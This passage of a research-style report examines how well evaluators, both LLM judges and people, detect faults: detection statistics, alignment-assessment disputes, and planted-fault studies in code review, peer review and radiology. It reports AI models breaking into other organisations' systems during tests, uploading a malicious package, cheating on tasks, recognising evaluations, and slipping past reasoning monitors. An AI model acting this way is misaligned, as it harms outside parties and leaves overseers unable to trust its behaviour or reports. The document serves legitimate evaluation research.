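| GPT-5.4 | One | 11% | 18% | 2.14 | 0.16 |
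| | Ten | 21% | 18% | 1.72 | −0.05 |
| | None | 10% | 27% | 1.89 | 0.33 |
| o3 | One | 10% | 22% | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| | Ten | 13% | 33% | 1.57 | 0.34 |
| | None | 3% | 52% | 1.83 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4 | One | 15% | 7% | 2.51 | −0.22 |
| | None | 66% | 2% | 1.64 | −1.23 |

(The researchers did not run Claude Opus 4 with all ten definitions.)

Losing the definition affected the judges in different ways. GPT-4.1 became worse at telling manipulated replies from clean ones, while its threshold hardly moved. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 went from missing 22% of manipulated replies to missing 52%, mostly because its threshold rose. Its false alarms fell from 10% to 3%, and its d′ fell only from about 2.05 to 1.83. Claude Opus 4's threshold fell instead. It missed almost no manipulated replies but flagged two thirds of the clean ones, and its d′ fell by more than GPT-4.1's.

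But the averages obscure some losses of discrimination. Without the definition, o3's d′ on safetyism dropped from about 2.96 to 0.91, and its misses rose from 1% to 88%. Without mentioning manipulation, the single-category instructions for safetyism asked whether the reply had answered the question, which makes a refusal to discuss pizza easy to spot. A judge looking for hidden intentions in general could easily mistake the same refusal for ordinary caution. On commercial manipulation, though, o3 did somewhat better without the definition, catching 56% of cases instead of 36% with only slightly more false alarms.

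Vagueness was the hardest category to catch without a definition. GPT-4.1 missed 96% of the vague replies, and GPT-5.4 and o3 missed nearly all of them. With the definition, the three missed between 23% and 53%. Without it, they may well have noticed the hedging and judged it harmless, since vague phrasing was the first cue on the list they were given. Srivastav and colleagues found some support for this in the written reasoning of another judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, which often explained away manipulative replies as benign.

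On selective personalisation, the category closest to sycophancy, GPT-4.1 missed slightly fewer cases without the definition (16.5%, down from 20%), but its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 33.5%. Claude Opus 4 caught every case but flagged 92.5% of the clean replies.

### Why a list of ten definitions helped so little

The judges seem to have struggled for reasons beyond not knowing the categories. The full list of ten definitions reduced misses for all three judges that received it, but by d′, GPT-5.4 and o3 discriminated slightly worse with the list than with no definitions. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that the list improves detection because it raised F1, a score that combines precision with the hit rate. However, when half the test set is manipulated, a judge can raise its F1 by flagging more readily.

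The scoring may explain some of the false alarms. Each reply was labelled for only one category, so a judge that correctly noticed a different fault in a "clean" reply was counted as raising a false alarm. GPT-4.1 flagged 88% of the clean replies in the political set when it had all ten definitions, compared with 1% when it had only the political definition. Small models wrote those replies, so some may really have been vague or inaccurate. The researchers point out that overlapping categories cannot explain the misses in the same way, because the planted manipulation was there.

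Asking ten questions separately would avoid a crowded list, but the false alarms would add up. If each question had a 10% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, a clean reply would get at least one false flag 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Any evaluator who checks for many possible faults has this problem to some extent.

A newer model did not clearly help either. Compared with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher d′ without a definition and a lower one with it. Both models have since been superseded, so the exact rates matter less than how the errors shifted between settings. The rates are also probably better than they would be in practice, because the researchers made the manipulation obvious and confined it to single replies. We don't know whether people would show the same pattern. Ordinary users seldom notice covert steering, but nobody gave professional raters these 4,000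 replies.

### When the property is rare

Half of the replies in each test set were manipulated. Most of the ten categories are probably much less common in real use, so a larger share of flags for them would be false alarms, even if the judge's error rates stayed the same.

Let π be the prevalence, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Manipulated replies make up a share π of the total, and the judge flags a share h of them, so correct flags make up hπ of all replies. Clean replies make up 1 − π, and the judge wrongly flags a share f of those, or f(1 − π) of the total. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, which is Bayes' rule applied to a flag:

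precision = hπ ÷ [hπ + f(1 − π)]

Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are manipulated. Without a definition, GPT-4.1 would catch 80 of them but also flag 1,881 of the 9,900 clean replies, so only about 4% of its 1,961 flags would be correct. The o3 model, which flags fewer replies, would catch 48 manipulated replies, miss 52 and wrongly flag 297 clean ones, so about 14% of its flags would be correct.

| Judge | 50% manipulated | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
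|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one definition | 90% | 49% | 8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, no definition | 81% | 32% | 4% | 0.4% |
| o3, no definition | 94% | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, no definition | 60% | 14% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Even the correct definition only doubles GPT-4.1's precision at 1% prevalence. At that prevalence, a judge with an 80% hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% for half of its flags to be right. Every judge in the study had a far higher average false-alarm rate.

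These calculations treat each reply separately, which may be too pessimistic about a whole audit. Without a definition, GPT-4.1 flagged 96.5% of the replies that promoted a brand and 32% of the clean replies in the same set. If a model promoted Mercedes in every answer about cars, an auditor who sorted the flags by topic would see that nearly all the car answers were flagged, compared with about a third of the rest. She could notice this even if only 1% of the traffic was about cars. But she would have to sort by the right variable, and a manipulation aimed at lonely users, for example, would not stand out in a list of topics.

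### When the evaluator reports nothing

The same reasoning works in reverse for a report that mentions no problem. If p is the probability that a system has the property before anyone examines it, then after a clean report the probability is

p(1 − h) ÷ [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have the property and an evaluator never raises a false alarm. If her hit rate is 25%, she misses 75 of the 100 and correctly clears the other 900 systems. The chance that a system she has cleared has the property is 75 in 975, or 7.7%, not much lower than the original 10%. If her hit rate is 90%, the chance is 10 in 910, or 1.1%.

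Both reports would look the same to a client. They could even be the same document, because hit rates differ between properties. The automated auditor in AuditBench, for example, had a hit rate of 94% for concern for animal welfare but 27% for deference to mistaken users. If each property had a starting probability of 10% and the auditor raised no false alarms, a report that mentioned neither would reduce the probability of the first to 0.7% and of the second to 7.5%. A client would therefore find it hard to interpret "The auditor found nothing else" without a hit rate for each property they have in mind.

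The 10% is arbitrary, but a client who would start from a different figure can still use the result. A clean report multiplies the odds that the property is present by (1 − h) ÷ (1 − f), whatever those odds were. Two clients who start from different odds but agree on the evaluator's error rates should therefore change their odds by the same factor.

If one reply in ten is manipulated and the models judge without a definition, a reply that o3 clears still has a 5.6% chance of being manipulated, compared with about 0.7% for one that Claude Opus 4 clears. Claude's clearances are therefore more believable than o3's. Its flags are less believable, though, because it clears only a third of the clean replies, and somebody has to deal with the false alarms.

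An evaluator may also report nothing because she never saw the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. The company had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search that selected them had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. In August, it found a fourth incident in that set. Any judge model reading the original selection would have missed this incident, however good its definition. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

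### The dispute over alignment assessments

Before releasing a model, some developers publish an alignment assessment, which looks for signs that the model deceives people or pursues goals its developers did not intend. Much of the disagreement about these assessments concerns their hit rate, meaning how often they detect such problems when they exist, although the participants seldom put it that way.

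The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised the problem in a critique of the report on Claude 4, asking whether Anthropic would "have observed the same things" even if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. Anthropic had run its tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide that training, so any model it released would pass most of them. Such a model might be safe, or it might behave well only in the situations tested, or it might recognise when it was being tested. In the notation above, a model with the fault would be almost as likely to get a clean report as a model without it, so the report would barely change the odds that the model had the fault.

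Several of the report's co-authors replied that they had wanted to avoid missing warning signs that were easy to catch, and had not offered the assessment as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. One argued that if the model were deceptive, an earlier snapshot or a similar previous model would very probably have slipped up at some point. Another relied mainly on the model's limited abilities, doubting that it could fake good behaviour without leaving traces in its written reasoning. A co-author was "genuinely unsure" whether the audit had missed important misbehaviour, and invited sceptics to look for some.

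The argument from earlier snapshots is somewhat persuasive for deception, because a model presumably has to become good at deceiving before it can deceive undetected. The argument is weaker for faults that no test provokes. For example, a model that defers to mistaken users only on subjects the tests don't cover would look fine in every snapshot.

Anthropic's claims for these methods have been fairly guarded. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic said its general arguments gave "significant reassurance" but did not consider them sufficient on their own. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the model's own misaligned actions would substantially enable a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that report with access to unpublished material and agreed.

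METR agreed with Anthropic on the overall risk but not on all of the evidence. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates Anthropic's main claims separately. METR agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, but it rated as "uncertain" the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. It therefore doubted how much could be inferred from the clean result.

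METR gave two main reasons. First, the model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not investigated in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that if a model's behaviour depends on being evaluated, a finite set of tests cannot be treated as a sample of what it does elsewhere. Second, outside testing had found minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so METR suspected that there was more. In its own tests, for instance, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though the set-up and the checks for cheating differed. Cheating on a programming task is very different from sabotage, and METR treated it as only weak evidence of misaligned goals. But a second evaluator's findings are one of the few ways to check what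 share of problems the first one catches.

METR also objected to the evidence that the model lacked the ability to cause serious harm. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom said in their final answers that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first given more positive answers and changed them after the company followed up. Anthropic revised its report in March, and METR withdrew eight of its objections, but none of the eight concerned whether the assessment could catch misalignment.

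METR was more confident partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In January, an early version of the model had been involved in the fourth break-in that Anthropic would discover in August, but nobody knew this yet. The break-in happened during a test, so METR's remark about public use was still correct. However, a record with no known incidents is also a clean report, and its value depends on whether somebody looked in the right place.

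In its later account of the four incidents, Anthropic concedes much of the critics' point about coverage. It wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope, so detection failed at the first stage. Anthropic has added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

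The incidents could also have gone unnoticed. When Anthropic later ran new monitors over the transcripts, those that read a model's written reasoning after the event missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen did catch the incident.

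The incidents do not refute the narrower conclusion about catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to evade oversight, and it regards the behaviour as a more severe form of faults it had already described. However, the incidents count against reading an assessment as a complete list of a model's faults, which its co-authors had never claimed it was.

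With outside review, a finding can also be lost between the evaluator and the reader. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, though it allowed publication with one minor point reworded. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no veto over the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information or withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these conditions helps readers judge them, but if a criticism is missing from the report, that is weak evidence that METR didn't have it.

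METR recommends that developers set aside some assessment methods that they never use to guide training, and that they attack their own review processes to find out what those processes miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside assessors working within companies could examine whether automated alignment evaluations would catch severe misalignment. An assessor could use an auditing game to measure the evaluations' hit rate on planted faults, but she would still have to argue that the same rate applies to faults nobody thought to plant.

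## How far a bare instruction helps: planted-fault studies in other professions

Experimenters have tested inspectors in other professions by planting known faults in a document, program or scan and counting how many they report. Experimenters can also vary what they tell or teach the inspectors beforehand. Because everyone examines the same material, a large difference between randomly assigned groups probably comes from the instruction or training. The planted faults also provide a right answer to score against, which most studies of people rating AI outputs lack.

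### Code reviewers and security

In many software companies, a second developer reads each change to a program before it goes into use. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 developers the same change to review, 160 lines of Java that let users register for a web service. It contained two security faults. The code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file whenever a database query failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

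The researchers varied the briefing. A control group heard nothing about security. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability. Two more groups got the same instruction and a checklist, with 22 items for one group and only the seven relevant to this code for the other. Both checklists covered the two planted faults.

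| Briefing | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but its own count is 28 of 41, which is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues describe this as an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but the figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in probability when the outcome is common. Across both faults, the control group found 12% of those present and the other three groups found 54%, about four and a half times the control group's rate.

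Nobody taught these developers anything about MD5 or log files, so the instruction must mostly have prompted them to use what they already knew. Their explanations fit this. Control reviewers who missed the password in the log most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security, such as the structure of the code. Those who missed MD5, with or without the instruction, most often said they lacked the knowledge. The checklists may have added so little because a reminder to check the algorithm doesn't help someone who thinks MD5 is safe, like the reviewer with a checklist who had considered it "a good choice".

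Only one control reviewer found the password in the log, in a task where nobody mentioned security. That reviewer worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs, and had applied those warnings to the task.

The study does not report false alarms. Instructed reviewers might also have complained about many harmless lines, though a lucky guess is less likely to identify a specific fault than to give a correct "yes" when the question is whether a transcript is manipulative. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it, so the participants may have been unusually motivated.

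### Journal reviewers and a day's training

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested training on reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. Just over 600 reviewers agreed to take part, and the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

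All the reviewers reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial, another received a self-taught package based on the same material, and a third group received no training. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third paper about six months after the training. The table shows how many of the nine major errors they reported on average.

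| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, training helped participants find about one more of the nine errors. On the third, the advantage shrank to between half and two thirds of an error and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. It shrank partly because the untrained group did somewhat better, though the third paper may have been easier.

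Schroter and colleagues call the effect slight, and in absolute terms it was, since trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors. It looks larger relative to the variation between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later discussion of peer review, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so one additional error is about half a standard deviation. About four in five reviewers in each training group thought their reviews would improve.

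The trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended it, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right verdict on a paper with nine major errors, but the trial included no sound paper, so its results cannot show whether training improved reviewers' judgment or just made them harsher.

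*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) is a later analysis of which errors reviewers found in the same trial. Reviewers reported biased randomisation most often. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors, or stopped writing them down, once they had enough to reject a paper. The counts would then understate what they noticed or could have found.

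The training included practical exercises, but Schroter and colleagues do not describe any in which reviewers searched a paper for known errors and then learned which ones they had missed, so the trial provides little evidence of what such feedback could achieve. Other research on reviewers gives no reason to expect much from short courses. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no measurable effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied widely between trials.

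Planted faults are easy to score. Two researchers who independently counted the major errors each review reported reached an intraclass correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.65 for pairs of editors who rated the overall quality of the same reviews.

### Radiologists and the gorilla

People often miss something in plain view because they are focused on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, many viewers counting basketball passes in a video fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume walking through the game.

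Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked radiologists and novices to search a stack of chest scans for lung nodules, which can be a sign of cancer, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into a few of the images. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023), which summarises the experiment, reports that four of the 24 radiologists and none of the novices noticed the gorilla. The exact 95% confidence interval for the radiologists' detection rate is about 5% to 37%.

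Everyone had the same briefing about nodules and no one was trained to spot gorillas, so this experiment compared levels of expertise. Expertise may have helped a little, but four people against none is weak evidence. In other research, skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to see the gorilla in the video, but the 2023 study found that expertise can also make people more likely to miss something unexpected.

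*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) is a review that covers five radiology papers of this kind. Some of the studies used things a doctor would want to know about, such as a large breast mass, and radiologists missed some of those too. This partly answers the fair objection that spotting gorillas is not a radiologist's job.

The breast mass and the gorilla nevertheless test different things. An incidental finding is a clinically relevant discovery outside the purpose of a scan. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019), radiologists train to detect incidental findings and may have search strategies for them, so they seldom come across one by chance. A radiologist who finds a breast mass while looking for lung nodules is like a tester who was trained to recognise a property but not briefed on it. The gorilla, which no radiologist is trained to look for, is the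 closest of these cases to a fault that is new to the whole field, and most of the experts missed it.

### Why the instruction did more than the training

The instruction to look for security faults raised detection of each fault by about 40 percentage points. Training raised the share of major errors that the journal reviewers found by 9 to 11 points. These gains come from different tasks, so they don't show that telling people what to look for works about four times as well as teaching them.

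But the code reviewers in the control group were not thinking about security, whereas looking for flawed methods is a large part of a journal reviewer's job. The BMJ reviewers also had the journal's standard guidance and knew that the papers belonged to a study. In effect they were already briefed, and the trial measured what a short course adds to a briefing. Braz's team measured the effect of the briefing itself, on people most of whom had some of the relevant knowledge.

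An instruction should therefore help most when people have knowledge they are not using. Braz and colleagues cite a similar result for writing code. In experiments by Naiakshina and others, 20 computer science students were told nothing about security, and none of them stored passwords safely. Another 20 were told to produce a secure solution, and 12 of them managed at least some protection.

An additional instruction should do little for people who are already looking. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found that emails reminding journal reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely the papers were reported. This supports the point only indirectly, because the outcome was the papers' completeness, not how many faults the reviewers caught. The review also concluded that training may slightly improve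 reviewers' ability to detect errors.

When reviewers lack the knowledge to find a fault, it may be better to bring in someone who has it. The 2016 review of peer-review trials found that adding a statistical expert improved the final manuscript. Before running their experiment, Braz's team tried the code on two security engineers. Both engineers knew what MD5 was, and each found both faults before reading the checklist, though two people are too few to establish a success rate.

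How much a briefing would help an AI evaluator therefore depends on what she can already recognise. A tester who knows that models abandon correct answers under pressure may need only the word "sycophancy" to start checking for it. Definitions may have had less effect on the chatbot users planning a trip to Paris partly because they lacked such knowledge, although they also had another task to do.

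### Whether a briefing makes people miss other things

A reviewer has limited time and attention, so the more she gives to security, the less she may have for other problems. The gorilla experiment, which is usually cited as evidence of this trade-off, doesn't measure it, because every participant was looking for nodules. To estimate the trade-off, Drew's team would have needed another group of radiologists who examined the same scans without a specific target, and some of them might have missed the gorilla as well.

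People also miss things that fall well within their instructions. In an experiment by Pammer and colleagues, described in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, participants looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and over half missed an adult or child standing close by. Participants were looking for hazards, so a narrow briefing cannot explain these misses, which were probably due to the very short viewing time.

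Radiologists who have noticed one abnormality in an image are less likely to notice others, as *Inattentional blindness in medicine* points out. An evaluator whose briefing leads her quickly to the fault it describes may likewise relax too early. Braz and colleagues considered whether their control group did poorly because reviewers stopped looking after finding one fault. They recalculated the results as if every reviewer who found one fault had found both, and the instruction still had a significant effect.

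Their experiment provides some evidence against a severe narrowing effect, at least within a category. A single instruction about security raised detection of two quite different faults, a password in a log and an outdated algorithm. The seven-item checklist directed attention even more narrowly and did not reduce detection of either fault, but both were on the checklist. The researchers had also tried to remove every other problem from the code, so the study cannot show whether the instructed reviewers would have overlooked an ordinary bug.

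None of the three studies compared briefed and unbriefed people on faults outside the briefing. The nearest comparison in the evidence so far is AuditBench, a study of automated auditing. Giving the auditor summaries of test conversations made it much better at finding deference to mistaken users and much worse at finding a concern for animal welfare. The summaries influenced where the auditor looked, but they were not instructions. The researchers could measure both effects because they had planted both behaviours.

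A small change to the code-review experiment would provide the missing figure for people. The researchers could plant ordinary bugs alongside the security faults, mention security to half of the reviewers, and count everything. Suppose that a program has two security faults and ten ordinary bugs, and that the instruction raises detection of the security faults from 12% to 54% but lowers detection of the bugs from 50% to 35%. The average reviewer would then find 4.6 faults instead of 5.2. A study that counted only the security faults would report a great success. (The bug figures are invented, and the true cost could be zero.)

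Until somebody measures this harm, evaluators can limit it by searching with an open instruction first, writing down what they find, and only then reading the list of named properties. The reverse order doesn't work because evaluators can't choose to forget the list once they have read it. Anthropic's auditing game followed the first order, with teams doing a day of open-ended investigation before they learned which odd behaviour they had to explain.

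### From fixed material to a system that answers back

In these studies the fault is always in front of the inspector. A manuscript contains the same errors whoever reads it, and MD5 stays on the same line of the program. The studies therefore measure only noticing, naming and reporting. An AI system has to produce the behaviour before an evaluator can notice it.

A briefing may help more with an AI system than with a manuscript, because the evaluator can use it to provoke the behaviour. If a model abandons a correct answer in 10% of disagreements, a tester with no briefing who happens to disagree with it twice has a 19% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.9²). A tester who is told to check for it and stages 20 disagreements has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). A code reviewer cannot make a fault appear more often by knowing about it. But the briefing may also have a larger downside with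 an AI system, because staging 20 disagreements takes time that the tester might have spent on other kinds of conversation.

Findings are also harder to confirm because the model's behaviour varies between runs. A colleague can open the program and see MD5, but if he repeats the tester's question and disagrees with the answer, the model may not change it. The tester therefore needs to report a frequency, such as the model changing its answer in four of 40 disagreements. A second evaluator who sees no changes in five attempts has not contradicted her.

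The planted faults were also clearer than many properties of AI systems. Braz's team chose theirs partly because developers recognise them as vulnerabilities, and hardly anyone who knows about MD5 would defend using it. By contrast, raters who see the same flattering reply can disagree about whether anything is wrong with it. The planted faults were unusually concentrated as well. BMJ reviewers would not normally receive a paper with nine major errors, and some became suspicious and looked harder. Faults that nobody planted are not necessarily easier to find. An NHS summary of research on peer review mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

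Researchers could still use the design for AI evaluation if they tested recognising a property separately from provoking it. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) adapted the gorilla experiment to text by asking physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. An AI equivalent would give every evaluator the same saved transcripts, a few of them containing a property the instructions do not mention, and measure whether they notice, name and report it. A second group could then investigate the live model that produced the transcripts. If the first group recognised the property but the second seldom found it, the difficulty would probably be in provoking it.

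## How assessors are trained to recognise a construct, and how much it helps

The course for BMJ reviewers helped only slightly, and it apparently gave them no feedback on known errors they had missed. Psychologists have tested training that includes such feedback on assessors in personnel selection, who must infer constructs such as leadership much as AI evaluators must infer sycophancy.

### Assessment centres

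An assessment centre is a procedure in which candidates for a job or promotion take part in several exercises, such as a presentation, a group discussion and a meeting with an actor playing a subordinate. In each exercise, assessors rate the candidates on dimensions such as planning or interpersonal sensitivity, and they rate the same dimensions in more than one exercise.

Researchers commonly find that the ratings depend more on the exercise than on the dimension. A candidate might get 4, 4 and 5 on three dimensions for her presentation, then 2, 2 and 3 on the same dimensions for the discussion. If the ratings measured the dimensions well, her score for a dimension such as planning would be similar in both exercises.

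Perhaps the discussion was harder, or she really does plan better when nobody interrupts her. But the assessors may also have formed one overall impression of her in each exercise and based every score for that exercise on it, an error called halo. Training could correct only the halo error. A rater who scores an AI model's reply highly for accuracy, honesty and tone because they like it makes the same mistake.

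Assessors can also disagree about which dimension a behaviour belongs to. Suppose a candidate is presenting a software package to a buyer, who objects that her staff have no time to learn it. The candidate asks, "How do they handle orders now?" One assessor counts the question as interpersonal sensitivity, because he took an interest in the staff. Another counts it as problem analysis, because he was collecting facts he needed. A third counts it as both, so a single remark raises two scores and makes the dimensions look related.

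All three assessors noticed the question, so better observation would not make them agree. They need a rule for classifying it. One possible rule is that questions about facts count as problem analysis, while sensitivity requires a response to what the listener feels. The rule is partly arbitrary, but everyone who learns it will treat the question the same way. People who label AI transcripts face a similar choice when an assistant apologises and withdraws a correct answer, which could be politeness or sycophancy.

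### Teaching a standard or teaching observation

Early courses warned raters about common errors such as halo and leniency (scoring everybody too generously). Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 raters to this error training, to training aimed at accuracy, to both or to neither. Accuracy training made the ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy. A rater can get rid of halo by spreading out her scores, even if she doesn't know which of them should be higher.

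Bernardin and Buckley had proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative to error training. In the version that Filip Lievens used in the experiment that Wirz and colleagues later reanalysed, it went as follows:

1. The trainer defined each dimension.
2. The trainer gave examples of typical behaviour at different levels of performance.
3. Trainees read short descriptions of behaviour and assigned each one to a dimension and a level. The group discussed the answers and the trainer gave feedback.
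4. Trainees watched a recorded practice candidate and rated him.
5. The group discussed where their ratings differed, and the trainer gave feedback on them.

In other versions, the trainer ends by explaining why the practice candidate deserves a particular score on each dimension. Experts usually set these target scores. In one series of experiments, three graduate students with about three years' experience as assessors scored the test videos separately, then met to agree on final scores.

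If the experts who set the standard also supply the right answers, training can raise measured accuracy merely by teaching people to think like those experts. Lievens partly avoided this problem by using scripted candidates, but someone still had to decide what a good or bad performance looked like.

Behaviour-observation training is based on the idea that ratings go wrong because assessors lack information about what the candidate did. Trainees learn to separate observing from judging, for example by writing "interrupted the buyer twice" instead of "rude". They then sort their notes by dimension and base each rating on the behaviours they recorded. Lievens's version also included a practice candidate, discussion and feedback, so the two courses partly overlapped.

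Observation training mainly addresses the noticing stage of detection, while frame-of-reference training, which teaches assessors a shared standard, mainly addresses the naming stage. Lievens (2001) found that assessors with frame-of-reference training gave the most accurate ratings and untrained assessors the least accurate, with the observation-trained group in between. The frame-of-reference group was also better at telling the dimensions apart.

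This suggests that naming was the harder stage for these assessors. But the experiment made noticing unusually easy, since each assessor watched one person on video with nothing else to do. Observation training might help assessors more when they have to follow six people in a group discussion or read a thousand transcripts.

The managers in this experiment were more accurate than the students even though they distinguished less between dimensions, which the measure of accuracy may explain. Borman's differential accuracy, which Wirz and colleagues used in their reanalysis, compares the ratings with the true scores one dimension at a time:

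BDA = (1 ÷ d) × Σ Z(rⱼ)

Here d is the number of dimensions, rⱼ is the correlation across candidates between the ratings and the true scores on dimension j, and Z is a standard transformation that researchers apply to correlations before averaging them. A manager with a sound overall impression of the candidates could rank them roughly correctly on every dimension, even if she gave each one nearly the same score on all three. Leniency also doesn't affect the measure, because adding a point to every rating leaves the correlations unchanged.

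### The size of the gain

Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds of training on four outcomes: halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy. Frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy more than observation training did. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and again found frame-of-reference training effective. However, the gain depended on the measure of accuracy, and was largest for Borman's measure and for behavioural accuracy, which concerns what raters observed and remembered rather than the scores they gave.

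Any single figure for the effect of this training therefore depends on the mix of measures used to calculate it. In an invented example, training improves one measure by 0.8 standard deviations and another by 0.2. The average gain would be 0.65 in a review where three quarters of the results use the first measure, and 0.35 in a review with the opposite mix, although the training was equally effective in both. The two meta-analyses divide up accuracy differently, so a difference between their averages would not show that training had become more or less effective.

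Some trials report something other than accuracy as their main result. Mulder, Jorgensen and colleagues (2013), in *The evaluation of a frame-of-reference training programme for intern psychometrists*, randomly divided 22 South African students into a trained and an untrained group. Their main finding was that participants became more familiar with two of the exercises, which does not show that they rated candidates more accurately.

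The gain can also be expressed as the number of untrained people needed to match a trained one. In teams that Wirz and colleagues simulated from Lievens's data, three untrained psychology students were about as accurate as one student with frame-of-reference training, and it took ten untrained students to match three with that training. Among managers, ten untrained people together were less accurate than one person with that training.

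Wirz and colleagues suggest that untrained managers rated candidates holistically, and the arithmetic of averages shows why this would limit a team. Suppose that a rating contains one error that all assessors share and another that is peculiar to each of them. The variance of the error in the average rating of n assessors is then

shared error variance + (individual error variance ÷ n)

Adding assessors shrinks only the second term, the error they don't share. If every manager bases all three scores on one overall impression, averaging the scores of ten managers won't remove that error. Training can reduce the shared error, which may be why managers benefited from it more than students did. But the simulated teams of untrained managers all came from the same 45 people, so the results for large teams describe those 45 better than they describe managers in general.

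### What training changes in the ratings

Another way to study training is to examine why ratings differ. Ideally they differ because the candidates do, not because one assessor is stricter or sees a particular candidate differently from other assessors. Researchers pooled four experiments in which 471 American undergraduates had 45 minutes of either frame-of-reference training or a general lesson on assessing performance. The students then rated two real executives on video, one strong and one weak, on five dimensions. The table shows the main sources of variation in each group's ratings.

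| Source of variation | With frame-of-reference training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak candidate | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Assessors who disagree about how far apart the two candidates are | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Differences between dimensions for the same candidate | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| University where the session took place | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Unexplained, including how assessors treat particular dimensions | 25.9% | 39.3% |

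After training, the difference between the two executives accounted for more than half of the variation in ratings, up from a third. Trained and untrained students rated the strong executive similarly, but untrained students rated the weak one higher on five of six scales (the five dimensions and an overall rating). Training therefore did not simply make students harsher, since that would have lowered the strong executive's ratings too. With only two videos, though, something peculiar to the weak executive could have produced this pattern. The untrained group also had no practice video, so practice alone might explain part of the difference.

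The disappointing result in the row for dimensions cannot settle whether frame-of-reference training helps people tell dimensions apart, which is one of its aims. The experts had given the weak executive 2.7 on four of the five dimensions and 3.5 on the fifth, so there was little difference for the students to find. Lievens's experiment is better evidence that training helps people separate one construct from another.

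### Practice, feedback and content

Frame-of-reference training combines definitions, examples, practice and feedback, and most experiments compare the whole package with a control group that receives very little. *Rater training* (Hauenstein and McCusker, 2017) used a more demanding control group to separate the effects of these parts. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The training content made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

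This result is awkward for anyone planning a course, because definitions and examples are the easiest part to write down and hand out. It also means that an organisation cannot judge such a course by inter-rater agreement alone.

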